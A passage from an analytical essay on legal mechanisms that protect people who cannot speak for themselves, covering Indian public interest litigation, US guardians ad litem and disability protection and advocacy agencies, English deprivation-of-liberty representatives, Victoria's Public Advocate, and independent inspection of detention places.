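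A lower success rate could have causes other than less sympathetic judges. Activists may have won the easy cases first and gone on to harder ones, or poor claimants may have had worse lawyers. Gauri thinks it unlikely that such changes would have both hurt the disadvantaged and helped the advantaged so much. He concludes that the figures support, but do not prove, the suspicion that judges had become less receptive. The figures also cover fundamental rights cases in general, 80% of which were filed by individuals, so they are weak evidence of how strangers' petitions fare.

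Gauri also left out disputes about the quality of city life, which had become a prominent part of public interest litigation. This may make the picture look better than it was, because in such disputes a poor person may be living on the land that the claimant has asked the court to clear.

### People who were not in court

The legal anthropologist Anuj Bhuwania made that the focus of his 2017 book *Courting the People*. The Mercatus Center's interview *Anuj Bhuwania on Public Interest Litigation* introduces the book as an account of a procedure so flexible that judges can in effect make law. Other critics think public interest litigation was a good idea that went wrong, but Bhuwania thinks it was "a tragedy to begin with", because judges who put just outcomes ahead of procedure remove the protections that poor people need when the outcome goes against them.

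Delhi's slum clearances are his strongest evidence. In 2000, in a case the engineer Almitra Patel had brought about the city's rubbish, the Supreme Court said that giving squatters free alternative land was "like giving a reward to a pickpocket". In 2003 the Delhi High Court ordered the authorities to clear settlements from the banks of the river Yamuna, and in 2004 demolition crews drove tens of thousands of people from their homes there. Residents often had no part in the cases that decided whether they could stay. An owner bringing an ordinary property suit would have had to name the occupants and prove a claim against them, but a petitioner in public interest litigation could speak for the whole city, and judges could rely on reports that the residents had never seen.

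Bhuwania also objects that judges can take a case away from the person who brought it. In the 1980s the journalist Sheela Barse petitioned on behalf of children held in jails. The court told district judges to inspect the jails and asked the states to report how many children they held. The states were slow to answer and the court kept postponing hearings. In 1988 Barse asked to withdraw the petition, complaining of the delays. The judges refused to end the case, removed her from it and made the Supreme Court Legal Aid Committee the petitioner.

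The judges had a good reason to keep the case going. The rights belonged to the children, who should not have lost their hearing because Barse was frustrated. But the judges replaced a critic of their own delays with a committee attached to their own court. They could have kept the case and looked for another advocate as independent as Barse.

Defenders point to the procedure's achievements. K. G. Balakrishnan, then Chief Justice, argued in *Growth of Public Interest Litigation in India* (2008) that the courts had used it repeatedly to protect disadvantaged groups. During the droughts of 2001, petitioners forced the government to reveal how much grain it had in storage. Gauri adds that later litigation showed that states could afford to extend food programmes, including free school lunches, although officials had said otherwise. He also complains that critics compare real courts with imaginary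 legislatures. In 2008 India's parliament passed 16 of its 36 bills in under 20 minutes each. The procedure has also helped slum residents. In 2019, on a petition by the politician Ajay Maken, the Delhi High Court held that the authorities may not evict them without first surveying the settlement and dealing with their claims to new housing.

How far Bhuwania is right depends on whether the procedure caused the clearances or only made them easier for judges who already disliked slums. Gauri's figures give some support to the idea that attitudes changed. But a court with stricter rules would have had to hear the residents first, whatever its judges thought of them. The quarry case and the slum cases also differ in who stood to lose. Waiving formalities so that a ward can be heard against the state does little harm if the state can answer. Waiving notice to poor people who are about to lose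 their homes is much harder to justify, and a court can waive the other formalities while still requiring notice.

### The court in 2025 and 2026

Weaker petitions have made Indian judges more wary. In *State of Uttaranchal v. Balwant Singh Chaufal* (2010), a dispute over who could be a state's chief law officer, the court ordered the petitioners to pay 100,000 rupees. According to ELAW, it also told judges to encourage genuine petitions and curb those filed for other motives. Judges order many kinds of petitioners to pay costs, a risk that people who accused bad guardians in Athens did not face. A volunteer who is unsure of the facts may therefore decide not to petition.

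The court had 3,525 public interest cases pending in March 2026, some dating from the 1980s. Bakshi (2026) reports in *You Represent The Nation, Don't Convert Issues Into PILs Overnight* that Justice P. S. Narasimha told a young lawyer in September to think carefully before filing such petitions. Chief Justice Surya Kant has also tightened control over which judges hear them. The Hindustan Times' *CJI Surya Kant pulls two cases from justice Ahsanuddin Amanullah* (2026) describes how he took two cases from a colleague in November, after telling the judges to keep to the subjects he had assigned them. This prevents petitioners from shopping for a friendly judge. It also makes a letter to one sympathetic judge less likely to start a case, as Batra's letter did.

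In July 2026 a lawyer, Narendra Mishra, wrote to Chief Justice Surya Kant alleging that police had used excessive force against students protesting over a leaked examination paper. The court declined to act. When reports said that Surya Kant had refused to list a petition, he replied that nobody had filed one, according to Prokerala's *CJI Surya Kant says no petition was filed in SC*. "How can I treat the representation as a writ petition?" he asked. His predecessors had done that for Prem Chand, although the students, unlike him, were mostly free to file for themselves. In October the court did open a case on a lawyer's letter, this one asking it to punish a branch of the opposition Congress party for contempt over a post about the Chief Justice (Roy, *Supreme Court initiates case based on lawyer's letter seeking contempt action*). Contempt has its own rules, and opening a case does not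 decide it, but the contrast is awkward because judges created the letter procedure for the powerless.

Other steps may help wards more. In July the court agreed to consider a protocol for hearing urgent threats to life and liberty at any hour. Its registry has also told lawyers and litigants to mark new petitions from disabled people, people over 80, the very poor and those on legal aid. According to Asianet Newsable, these petitions used to get buried among nearly 800 new matters listed every Monday and Friday. The marking applies to petitions that somebody has already drafted and filed, so a prisoner who can only write a letter still has to get it past the registry.

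## Guardians ad litem, court visitors and public advocates

The Supreme Court of India had to improvise a way of finding out what was happening in the Faridabad quarries. Courts that deal with neglected children or adults with dementia regularly face the same difficulty, and most have a standard procedure in which the judge appoints someone to investigate.

In the United States, under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act of 1974, a state that takes certain federal grants must appoint a guardian ad litem for every child in an abuse or neglect case. The guardian, who may be a lawyer, a trained volunteer or both, must get a first-hand understanding of the child's situation and tell the court what would be best for the child. Many of the volunteers belong to Court Appointed Special Advocates (CASA) programmes. David Soukup, a judge, had the idea for these in 1977 because he worried that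 he was deciding children's futures on too little information. The programmes now serve more than 200,000 children a year.

### One child's guardian ad litem

Suppose a juvenile court in Ohio has placed a seven-year-old girl with foster parents because her mother neglected her, and has appointed a volunteer as her guardian ad litem. The appointment gives him access to records that a neighbour could not see. He reads the agency's file, visits the girl, and talks to her mother, her teacher and a grandmother who would like to take her in. The file may show that the mother missed four visits, and she may explain that the agency arranged them during her work shifts. If the girl needs a therapist, he tries to find one. Before the hearing he writes a report recommending where she should live and what help the family needs. The lawyers for the mother and the agency can dispute it, and the judge decides.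 Afterwards the guardian checks whether the agency is doing what the judge ordered.

*Ohio CASA Evaluation* (Crane, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) describes these tasks as investigation, facilitation, advocacy and monitoring. Monitoring is especially valuable in cases that stay open for years. A volunteer may also notice what professionals have missed. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on Court-Appointed Special Advocate Programs* (2026) describes a girl whose volunteer kept pressing for medical attention. A specialist admitted her to hospital at once, and doctors found an autoimmune disease of the skin and muscles. Annual reports feature the best stories, but a child with no persistent adult could plausibly have gone undiagnosed.

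A guardian ad litem does a different job from a lawyer who takes the child's instructions. If a child wants to go home and the guardian thinks home is unsafe, the guardian will recommend against her return, while her lawyer would argue for it. The official comments on a 2017 uniform guardianship act, which the Kansas Judicial Council (2024) reprinted when drafting its own version, say one person should not do both jobs for an adult because the roles often conflict and combining them is incompatible with due process. Practice for children varies between states, and a child with only a guardian ad litem may have nobody arguing for what she wants. Crane and colleagues held group discussions with 21 college students who had been in foster care. Many wished they had had more say in court and over where they lived, and wanted adults to believe them when they reported abuse.

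Lack of time is the most obvious weakness, as it was for the court's advocates in Rhode Island. Volunteers have far fewer cases, but most places do not have enough volunteers. In Ohio, 2,273 volunteers served 7,718 children in 2022. CASA of Arizona's *Ensuring Every Child Has a Voice* (2026) reports that just over 1,200 children had a volunteer during 2025, in a state with about 8,000 children in foster care.

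A ward can seldom sue a guardian ad litem over careless work either, because American courts generally grant guardians ad litem immunity from damages for acts within their appointment. In *Kurzawa v. Mueller* (1984), a federal appeals court reasoned that they could not do the job properly if they had to worry about angry parents suing in retaliation. The concern is fair, but the immunity also protects a guardian ad litem who never visited the child.

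This leaves the appointing judge as the main check. Lawyers who make a living from these appointments need the judge to choose them again, so they have a reason to write prompt and agreeable reports. Volunteers have no fees to lose, but their programmes depend on judges for cases. The National CASA/GAL Association's *Measuring the impact of the CASA/GAL model* (2024) calls the volunteer an agent of the court and argues that the court's opinion is the best measure of success. It cites a survey in which 93% of judges reported a positive experience with the programme. This is good evidence that judges find the volunteers useful, but a judge can be pleased with a report that was wrong about the child.

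### Do the volunteers help?

Children who had a volunteer are hard to compare with children who did not, because judges may choose which children get one. Osborne, Lawson and Manrique-Betanzos (2018), in *Who Gets a CASA?*, attribute the weakness of earlier research to this selection bias. If judges save volunteers for the hardest cases, these children may do worse on average even if every volunteer helps. If programmes prefer cases in which a volunteer can achieve something, the comparison will overstate the volunteers' effect.

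An early study partly avoided this problem. Leung (1996), in *Is the Court-Appointed Special Advocate Program Effective?*, compared children who had volunteers between 1987 and 1990 with two other groups, one of them made up of children who were referred to the programme but went without because it had run out of volunteers. The children with volunteers spent less time in care away from home. Children who missed out because of a shortage make a fairer comparison than children for whom a judge chose not to appoint a volunteer, although the available volunteers may still have gone to particular kinds of children.

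The largest study, *The Effect of CASA on Child Welfare Permanency Outcomes* (Osborne and colleagues, 2020), followed 31,754 foster children in Texas and came to a much less welcome conclusion. It counted a child as having a volunteer if the court had appointed one, regardless of how much the volunteer did. To make the children with and without volunteers comparable, the researchers estimated each child's chance of getting a volunteer from recorded characteristics and used it to weight the child. A child who had a one-in-four chance and got a volunteer counts as four children, and a child with the same chance who didn't get one counts as one and a third. If the estimates are good, the weighted groups should be alike in those characteristics.

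Children with volunteers had lower odds of "permanency" (leaving care for a lasting legal home) and of returning to their parents. Among those who did not return, they had higher odds of adoption, and among those who were not adopted either, lower odds of a relative becoming their permanent guardian. NCCPR's *#CASAsoWhite* (2019), a hostile piece by a group that campaigns against taking children from their parents, reports reductions of 20% for permanency and 16% for reunification, probably in the odds. It also says that the Texas CASA organisation commissioned and paid for the research. If so, the researchers had no obvious reason to seek unfavourable results.

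Kathleen LaValle, the president of Dallas CASA, replied that judges, not volunteers, decide how and when a child leaves care. That is true, but volunteers make recommendations to influence those decisions. A better defence is that permanency can be the wrong outcome. A volunteer who reports that a father is still violent lowers the reunification rate and may save the child from harm. But nobody has shown that such cases explain the Texas results.

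Crane and colleagues compared Ohio children who had a volunteer with two groups who did not, and the two comparisons gave very different results. The children with volunteers came from six counties, where courts had assigned the volunteers within 90 days of removal. One comparison group came from the same counties but had no volunteer for reasons of capacity or administration. The other came from counties of similar size with no programme. The table gives some of the estimates, adjusted for factors such as race, previous removals and the parents' mental health. A figure above 1 means the outcome was more common with a volunteer.

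| Outcome | Same counties | Other metropolitan counties, white children | Other metropolitan counties, children of colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still away from home at a given time | 0.51 | No clear difference | 1.25 |
| Return to family | 3.87 | 0.31 | No clear difference |
| Permanent placement | 10.02 | No clear difference | 0.50 |

A volunteer who gives a few hours a month is very unlikely to multiply a child's odds of a permanent placement by ten. The children without a volunteer probably differed from the others in ways the records did not capture. The comparison between counties is also problematic because their courts and services differ. Crane and colleagues write that this comparison showed no link with permanent placement anywhere, though their own estimates include the halving for children of colour. Their conclusion that the evidence suggests a benefit, with some exceptions,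 seems generous.

Crane and colleagues cite a 2004 evaluation by the research firm Caliber Associates as evidence of better services and quicker progress through the courts. But NCCPR, apparently describing the same study, reports longer stays in foster care and fewer placements with relatives. It also reports that volunteers spent an average of 4.3 hours a month on a white child's case and 2.67 on a Black child's.

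The Texas study deserves the most weight because of its size and how it handles selection, but it cannot adjust for things a judge noticed in the courtroom that nobody recorded. Assigning volunteers by lottery would avoid this problem. Where a programme has one volunteer for every six children, a lottery among equally urgent cases would be as fair as most other ways of choosing, and would show within a few years whether the volunteers help.

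### Visitors in adult guardianship

When a son asks a court to make him guardian of his mother, who has dementia, she may lose the right to choose where she lives, spend her own money or refuse treatment. Under the 2017 uniform act, a model law that American states can adopt, the court must first send a visitor with training or experience in conditions like hers. The visitor interviews her in person, explains her son's request and finds out what she thinks of it. The visitor also interviews the son, sees her home and any place she would probably move to, and talks to her doctors. The visitor's report must cover what she can still do for herself, whether something short of guardianship would be enough, and whether she needs a lawyer. The son should not nominate the visitor, and nobody who works for her care home should serve as the visitor.

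The Oregon Judicial Department's *Court Visitor's Report* (2023), the form visitors in that state fill in, has separate questions on whether the person objects to having a guardian, objects to the proposed one or would prefer someone else. The visitor must write down what the person expressed, and can record the answer as unknown. This is a simple way to stop a son's account of his mother's wishes from replacing her own.

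States have reduced these duties when adopting the act. The Maine Legislature's *§5-304. Appointment of visitor* requires a visitor to interview the person, but to visit the home only if the court orders it. The Kansas drafting committee made the visitor optional because it thought appointing one in every case would cost too much, but it required a lawyer for everyone facing guardianship.

There is far less checking after a guardian is appointed. The act requires guardians to send the court regular reports and lets the court appoint a visitor to look into them, but does not require a visit. For *Adult Guardianship Monitoring*, Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton (2021) surveyed 542 judges, guardians, officials and others in 46 states and Washington, D.C. When asked about visits after appointment, 39% said that no one visits and 13% said that court staff visit regularly. Also, 39% said that the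 court dismisses the person's lawyer after the appointment. The sample was not nationally representative, and Robinson and colleagues suspect that it leaned towards the better courts.

Hurme and Robinson (2022) report in *What's Working in Guardianship Monitoring* that Utah courts appointed visitors in 215 of about 24,000 active cases in 2020. In 40% of those 215 cases, the visitor's task was to find a guardian who had stopped filing reports. In only 9%, or about 19 cases, was it to check on the well-being of the person under guardianship. The pandemic may have made 2020 an unusually bad year, but the programme also had only 38 volunteers.

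Without visits, the court knows little beyond what the guardian tells it. Some of the people Robinson and colleagues surveyed called the reviews of guardians' reports "cursory", and one said that a court had done nothing about obvious billing irregularities. When New Mexico's state auditors sampled just over 300 cases in which somebody managed another adult's property, they found 194 warning signs, including missing documents and assets that nobody had accounted for. These signs don't prove theft, but the courts had already received the reports and had not questioned them before the audit.

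Some places do better. Every three years, Alaska sends a visitor to read the guardian's past reports, interview the person under guardianship and their caregivers, and recommend whether the guardianship should continue. A centre in Tampa, Florida, aims to see everyone under guardianship once a year, partly by using law and social work students. Students cost little and are independent of the guardian, but they may be too inexperienced to recognise subtle neglect.

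### Representatives who do not want to go to court

England and Wales have a scheme for adults who are confined in a hospital or care home and cannot consent to it. The home must ask the local council to authorise the confinement. If the council agrees, it also appoints a representative, usually a relative or friend, to stay in touch with the resident and help her challenge the decision in the Court of Protection. In some cases the council must also appoint an independent advocate.

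*AJ v a Local Authority* (2015), a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, shows how a woman with both kinds of helper could still wait six months for a challenge. AJ had vascular dementia and lived in an annexe of her niece's house. In June 2013 her niece and the niece's husband, Mr C, took her to a care home before going on holiday. The council treated the stay as respite care, though the family had made clear they could not go on as before. AJ said on arrival that she did not want to be there, and kept asking to leave.

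The council made Mr C her representative. He thought that she belonged in a care home and told the council's assessor that he had a conflict of interest. The assessor left Mr C in place and arranged for an advocate, Mr R. The two men did not speak until November, when Mr R realised that Mr C was not going to start a case. Mr R then agreed to act for her himself, and the challenge reached the court in December.

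Mr Justice Baker held that the council should never have appointed Mr C as AJ's representative. A representative must be someone who will support the resident in challenging her confinement if she wants to, and a relative who arranged the placement will usually find that difficult. Appointing an advocate as well does not correct the mistake. The advocate must act urgently, and the council must check that both are doing their jobs and, as a last resort, take the case to court itself. The resident's right to a hearing does not depend on her chances of winning. AJ's lawyers eventually stopped trying to get her out because her condition had worsened and no agency would care for her at home, but the case showed that staff were restraining her more than was recorded in her care plan.

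The ruling gave families and advocates a clear duty but did not settle how they should interpret a resident's wishes. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re RD & Ors (Duties and powers of RPRS and s.39D IMCAs)* describes a later case in which Baker considered when they should go to court. One resident, JW, seemed increasingly settled but always said he wanted to go home. The council eventually accepted that his case belonged in court. Earlier practices in choosing representatives also persisted. In *The London Borough of Hillingdon v JV & Ors*, the reason recorded in 2019 for choosing a woman's representative was that he could visit regularly and wanted the role, with no mention of whether he would challenge anything.

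On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed who gets these protections. Its 2014 decision in *Cheshire West* had treated people as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Anyone without the mental capacity to decide on their care could not consent to this, however happy they seemed. 39 Essex Chambers' *2026 UKSC 16 Summary* (2026) explains that seven judges have set that decision aside. Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff to weigh the type, length, effects and manner of the restrictions together. A person who lacks legal capacity can now give valid consent if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of the situation and can express that she accepts it, but not if there is serious doubt about her consent.

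The government expects far fewer authorisations in the long run. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". AJ would probably still qualify, because she objected from the first day. A quiet resident is at greater risk. The guidance warns that sedation, fear or a wish not to be a burden can hide an objection, but the care home's own staff will often be the first to judge whether she is content. If they wrongly decide that she is and do not refer her, she has no authorisation to challenge and no representative under the scheme.

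The court's change has some merit, because formal assessments do little for people who are plainly happy where they are and take up time that councils could spend on people like AJ. But this depends on telling the two groups apart, and the home has an interest in how residents are classified. As a precaution, someone independent could, at little cost, talk to a sample of the residents whom homes describe as content.

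### When the advocate becomes the guardian

AJ had a family, but some adults have nobody suitable to act for them, and some governments provide a public advocate for this reason. Victoria, in Australia, has had one since the 1980s. The office speaks up for people with disabilities, criticises poor services and investigates cases for the tribunal that appoints guardians. The tribunal can also make the Public Advocate a person's guardian when it finds no one else suitable, so people call the office the guardian of last resort.

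The Public Advocate's roles as guardian, advocate and investigator conflict. Suppose the Public Advocate, as guardian, moves a man with a brain injury into a group home that he hates. The official who would normally take up his complaint is the one who decided on the move. The office may also have investigated whether he needed a guardian before the tribunal appointed it. Victoria's 2019 guardianship law limits the problem by requiring guardians to follow a person's wishes as far as practicable and to override them only to prevent serious harm. The man can also ask the tribunal to reconsider the order, if he is able to or knows somebody who will ask for him.

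An office that combines the roles learns which group homes are bad by making decisions for hundreds of people, and it can press the government about them with evidence that an outside campaigner would lack. But it may be less willing to publicise failures that its own staff had a part in.

Alaska's system of court visitors has the same conflict of interest. The state's Office of Public Advocacy hires the 20 to 25 visitors who review guardianships every three years, and it also serves as public guardian. A visitor may therefore have to tell a court that the office paying her has looked after someone badly. Independent replacements are hard to find in small Alaskan towns, where people tend to know each other. Maryland instead has a board of outside volunteers review its public guardianships every two years.

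## Disability advocates with the right to enter institutions and sue the state

Federal law tries to keep the US protection and advocacy system for people with disabilities free of the conflict of interest that Alaska's court visitors face. It requires each agency in the system to be independent of any body that provides treatment or care. Mother Jones (2025) counts 57 of these agencies. Most are private non-profit groups, such as Disability Rights Iowa.

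### Willowbrook and the laws that followed

In 1972 the television reporter Geraldo Rivera exposed inhumane treatment at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The report caused a national outcry, and in 1975 Congress passed the Developmental Disabilities Assistance and Bill of Rights Act. To get federal money under the act, a state must set up a system to protect the rights of people with developmental disabilities, which are lasting conditions that begin early in life, such as Down's syndrome. Unlike reporters, the system's advocates now have a legal right to enter institutions and to come back.

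The 1975 act did not cover psychiatric patients. *Protection and Advocacy for People with Disabilities Budget Items* (Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, 2025) describes a months-long Senate investigation, led by Lowell Weicker in the 1980s, that found widespread abuse and neglect in psychiatric institutions. In 1986, Congress extended the system to people with mental illness. Later laws extended it to people with physical disabilities and added help with voting.

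The statute, which is part of *The Public Health and Welfare* in the U.S. Code, is also meant to keep a state from controlling the agency that investigates it. The federal government pays the agency directly. A governor may appoint no more than a third of its board, and most board members must be people the agency serves or those close to them, such as relatives, guardians and advocates. The state needs good cause to replace the agency and may not impose a hiring freeze that would hamper its work.

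### What an advocate can do

Suppose a cleaner in a group home sees staff tie a man with an intellectual disability to his bed. If she calls the agency, her complaint is enough to start an investigation. Without a complaint, the agency needs probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that abuse or neglect has occurred. The federal rule *Access to records*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the agency base that belief on newspaper articles or its own staff's observations.

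An advocate may then arrive without notice, and the home must let her in at once. She can go wherever residents go, photograph the rooms, interview staff and talk to the man in private. She doesn't have to tell the home whom she wants to see or why, which gives the people who talk to her some protection from retaliation. Like a prison inspector, she can also visit when no one has complained, to check conditions and tell residents about their rights.

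The home has three business days to hand over the records an advocate asks for. If a resident has died, or the agency has probable cause to believe a resident is in serious and immediate danger, the home has 24 hours and the agency does not need anyone's consent. The records include staff reports, video and the findings of other investigators. A home that misses the deadline must explain why in writing within one business day.

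The agency can use this evidence to publish a report that does not identify residents, alert the police or licensing officials, negotiate with the home, or sue, but it cannot order the home to do anything. The federal Administration for Community Living acknowledged in *DD Rule Webinar Slides* (2016) that agencies must often spend significant time and money to get the access the statute already entitles them to.

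### When a legal guardian objects

The agency may read an adult resident's records if he or his legal guardian consents, but the guardian, often a parent, may object. If the resident can't consent and has no guardian, the agency may read the records once it has a complaint or probable cause to suspect abuse or neglect. The same rule applies if the state is his guardian, so a state in Rhode Island's position could not block an investigation of its own care.

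If a person has a private guardian, an agency that has received a complaint or has probable cause must contact the guardian and offer help in resolving the problem. It may read the person's records only if the guardian then fails or refuses to act. If the person has a mental illness, the agency needs either a complaint or probable cause to believe that the person is in serious and immediate danger.

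Guardians of patients in Texas state facilities asked officials to keep advocates out. In *Opinion No. JC-0461* (2002), the Texas Attorney General concluded that the advocacy agency could meet residents without their guardians' consent, and could see records over a guardian's objection if it followed the required steps. Guardians elsewhere had argued that a guardian who looks into a complaint and decides in good faith to withhold the records has not failed to act. Federal courts in Iowa and Massachusetts rejected this argument because access to the records is meant to let the agency investigate. The current rule for developmental disabilities explicitly includes a guardian who refuses consent.

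The courts had good reasons, since residents may not report the people who control their daily lives, and even attentive parents can miss abuse when they visit. The mental illness rules quoted in the Texas opinion also require an agency to get appropriate consent before it takes formal action for a resident who has a guardian, except in an emergency. The agency can therefore investigate without taking over the guardian's decisions.

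### A state agency against its own state

In 2006 the Virginia Office for Protection and Advocacy began to investigate two deaths and an injury among patients in state mental hospitals. It asked the officials in charge for the hospitals' internal reviews of these incidents. The officials refused, citing a state law that kept such reviews confidential. When the office sued them in federal court, they argued that the court had no power to hear the case.

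They relied on sovereign immunity, which generally prevents people from suing a state in federal court without its consent. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), however, federal courts have been able to order a state official to stop breaking federal law, on the theory that an official who breaks it is not acting as the state. Judges admit this is a fiction, but without it a state could ignore many federal rights. The exception covers only orders about future conduct, so it does not allow damages from the state's treasury.

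Virginia was one of eight states that had given the advocacy work to a government agency. The agency had its own lawyers and could sue without the state attorney general's approval. An appeals court ruled against the agency, reasoning that a lawsuit between two parts of a state harmed the state's dignity more than a private lawsuit did.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two in *Virginia Office for Protection and Advocacy v. Stewart* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that immunity depends on the relief a plaintiff seeks, regardless of who the plaintiff is. The office alleged that state officials were continuing to violate federal law, and it sought an order requiring them to produce records. Virginia had chosen to have a public agency, and the officials conceded that a private one could have obtained the same order.

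Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a state agency had never before sued state officials in federal court. His dissent, reprinted on FindLaw, argues that part of Virginia would win and part would lose, and that a federal judge would decide which. He added that a state may let its agencies sue each other in its own courts without agreeing to such suits in federal court. Roberts called the difference between a private plaintiff and a state agency "the difference between eating and cannibalism". Scalia replied that most people would probably rather dispute a will with a relative than with a stranger.

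Roberts also feared that many such suits would follow. That seems unlikely, because an agency needs both a federal right of its own against the state and the power to sue without the state's permission, and Scalia knew of no other laws that had given an agency both. Under the dissent's approach, the office could still have sued in Virginia's courts. But the judges there belong to the same state as the hospitals, which is one reason to want a federal court for such cases.

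The ruling let the suit continue without deciding whether the office should get the reviews. By then, nearly five years had passed since the office opened its investigation. The law it used now gives hospitals three days to produce records, or 24 hours after a death. The current rule for developmental disabilities covers such reviews even if state law protects them, but an official can still make an agency go to court to get them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, pointed to the larger unsettled question of whether Congress may use funding to dictate how a state organises its own government. Virginia had not raised it, so the Court did not decide it.

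### Cases and results

Most cases are much smaller. Disability Rights Maine represented 1,198 clients in 1,430 cases in fiscal 2024, according to the Bangor Daily News' *As the ADA turns 35, groups fighting for disability rights could see* (2025). KFF Health News, in *Disability Rights Lawyers Threatened With Budget Cuts, Reassignments*, describes one such case in Iowa. Isaac Schreier, who is seven, has a disease that has broken his bones about 60 times. An insurer refused to pay for a $3,500 wheelchair that adjusts to whichever bones are broken. His father was committed to enforcing Isaac's rights but needed legal help, and he appealed and lost. Two lawyers from Disability Rights Iowa then filed a new appeal that cited state rules and earlier rulings, and the insurer paid for the wheelchair.

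In Mississippi, the agency has used its powers both to enter personal care homes and to sue them. Its staff can arrive unannounced, read the records and interview residents. By May 2025 it had filed more than 20 lawsuits in about a year and a half. Jane Carroll, its communications director, told the Mississippi Free Press that every case so far had ended with the home either closing or obtaining a licence that would bring regular monitoring (*Disability Rights in Mississippi Threatened Amid Federal Cuts, Funding Delays*). This is the agency's own account, and it doesn't include where the residents of the closed homes went.

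Some suits change practice across a state. Alabama's agency won a settlement that requires the state to evaluate or treat defendants who may be unfit for trial within 45 days of a referral. Before the settlement, people had waited in jail for long periods. In North Carolina, according to the Consortium, the agency obtained a ruling that foster children were in locked psychiatric institutions unnecessarily because the state lacked services elsewhere. Unlike the next friends in *Bolch v. Cooper*, another North Carolina case, an agency with a statutory duty to protect such children does not need a personal relationship with them to have authority.

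These examples show that the powers can work. But most of them come from the agencies and their allies, who were often asking Congress for money at the time, so we can't learn much from them about how often investigations fail or how much abuse the system prevents.

### Who pays the advocates

Direct federal payment protects the agencies from the states they investigate but makes them depend on federal money. Andy Imparato, who runs California's agency, told Mother Jones that most of the agencies get over 90% of their money from the federal government; his own gets 40%.

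In March 2025 Congress funded the system for the rest of the fiscal year, but some of the money arrived late. The journalist Bryce Covert reports that Disability Rights New Jersey received nothing from its main mental health grant in March or April. It laid off three people on 1 May and received a partial payment the next day. Six lawyers had already left. The agency cut its telephone hours from seven hours a day, five days a week, to five hours a day, three days a week, with interns covering a fourth day. It took on almost no new clients. Disability Rights Mississippi stopped accepting cases for about two weeks until delayed funds arrived. Federal officials said that they were paying in quarterly instalments and within the legal timetable, but an agency can't safely hire a lawyer with money that may not come. The late federal payments had much the same effect as a hiring freeze, which the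 law forbids states to impose on these agencies.

For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the system's funds from $148 million to $69 million, according to the National Disability Rights Network, which represents the agencies. Before Congress had voted, officials told the agencies to base their applications for mental health money on the proposed cut. New Jersey's director expected that losing two-thirds of that grant would leave only enough for existing commitments, chiefly a big lawsuit against the state. The agency would stop helping new callers who reported abuse and stop checking nursing homes and psychiatric wards, so it would lose much of its ability to find new cases.

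Congress rejected the cut. The president signed the spending act on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year, and TASH's *Washington Update* (2026) reports that the agencies received the same funding as the year before. In April the administration proposed cuts again, this time for fiscal 2027. NDRN's *What's Going On With Disability Programs in the President's Budget?* (2026) lists a 65% cut to the mental illness programme and the end of the programmes for voting access and for people whom the other grants do not cover. Family Voices' *The White House Releases Its FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved its own spending bill in June, when the Senate committee had not yet released one.

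The White House can also restrict the work without reducing the budget. *This White House Plan Threatens Funding That Helps Disabled Americans Vote* (Song, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would ban the use of federal grants for voter registration drives and "related activities". It gives the example of Amy Miller, a lawyer at Disability Rights Nebraska, who investigates nursing homes and offers residents voter registration forms on the same visits. The phrase "related activities" is vague enough to make a cautious agency give up more than the rule requires.

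### Families who want institutions to stay open

Some families accuse the agencies of trying to close places where their relatives are content. Many of the disputes concern *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions unnecessarily can be unlawful discrimination. In a 2025 report on its spending bill, *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, the House Appropriations Committee stressed that the ruling does not require states to move people who cannot cope with or benefit from life outside an institution, or who do not want to leave. The committee encouraged the health department to stop agencies from using their developmental disabilities grants for class actions against care facilities that meet licensing requirements. VOR, a group that campaigns for families' access to such facilities,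 asked supporters in *Report Language for FY 2026 CJS Appropriations* (2026) to press senators for the same language.

Advocates reply that many people live in institutions only because nobody has offered them anything else. The Consortium cites a young woman with quadriplegia who spent most of her teenage years in an acute care hospital in North Carolina. After the state's agency complained to the federal government, she was to get the equipment and care she needed to live in her own apartment. When a guardian chooses an institution, the only alternative may have been no care at all.

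Both sides can be right about different residents, but a class action may decide for all of them. A man who has lived in one place for 40 years could lose his home through a suit that neither he nor his guardian wanted, much as slum residents in Delhi lost theirs. The case for overriding a guardian is therefore much stronger when an advocate wants to inspect a home than when she wants to close it. But the committee's proposed ban is too broad, because a valid licence does not prove that residents are safe, and the ban would also block suits for better care inside the building. It would be better for judges to hear from residents and guardians before approving a closure, and for advocates to seek more places outside without removing the choice to stay.

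The administration has meanwhile moved away from *Olmstead*. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that states need not provide services that help disabled people stay at home (Armour, *People With Disabilities Fear Service Cuts as Trump’s DOJ Questions Legal Protections*, 2026). At the end of August the health department asked a court to strike out rule language telling states to favour community care (News From The States, *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement*, 2026). If states cut those services, more people will live in institutions, including some who would rather leave, and the agencies will have more places to inspect.

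## Inspecting places of detention before harm is reported

American disability advocates can visit an institution even when nobody has complained about it. A United Nations treaty, the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT), provides for visits to police stations, prisons, psychiatric hospitals and other places of detention in 96 countries, also without requiring a complaint.

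A man beaten by police last night may still be in their cell this morning. If he complains, they will probably hear of it before anybody can protect him. He may also believe the police are allowed to hit suspects, or not know whom to tell. *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (Petersen, 2018) describes a further risk in Hungary, where people who accuse a named officer of ill-treatment may face a slander charge if the authorities decide the accusation is unfounded. That decision may depend on a medical examination, which in many countries takes a few minutes, sometimes with police in the room. A prison that receives no complaints may therefore be treating its prisoners well, or its prisoners may be too afraid to complain.

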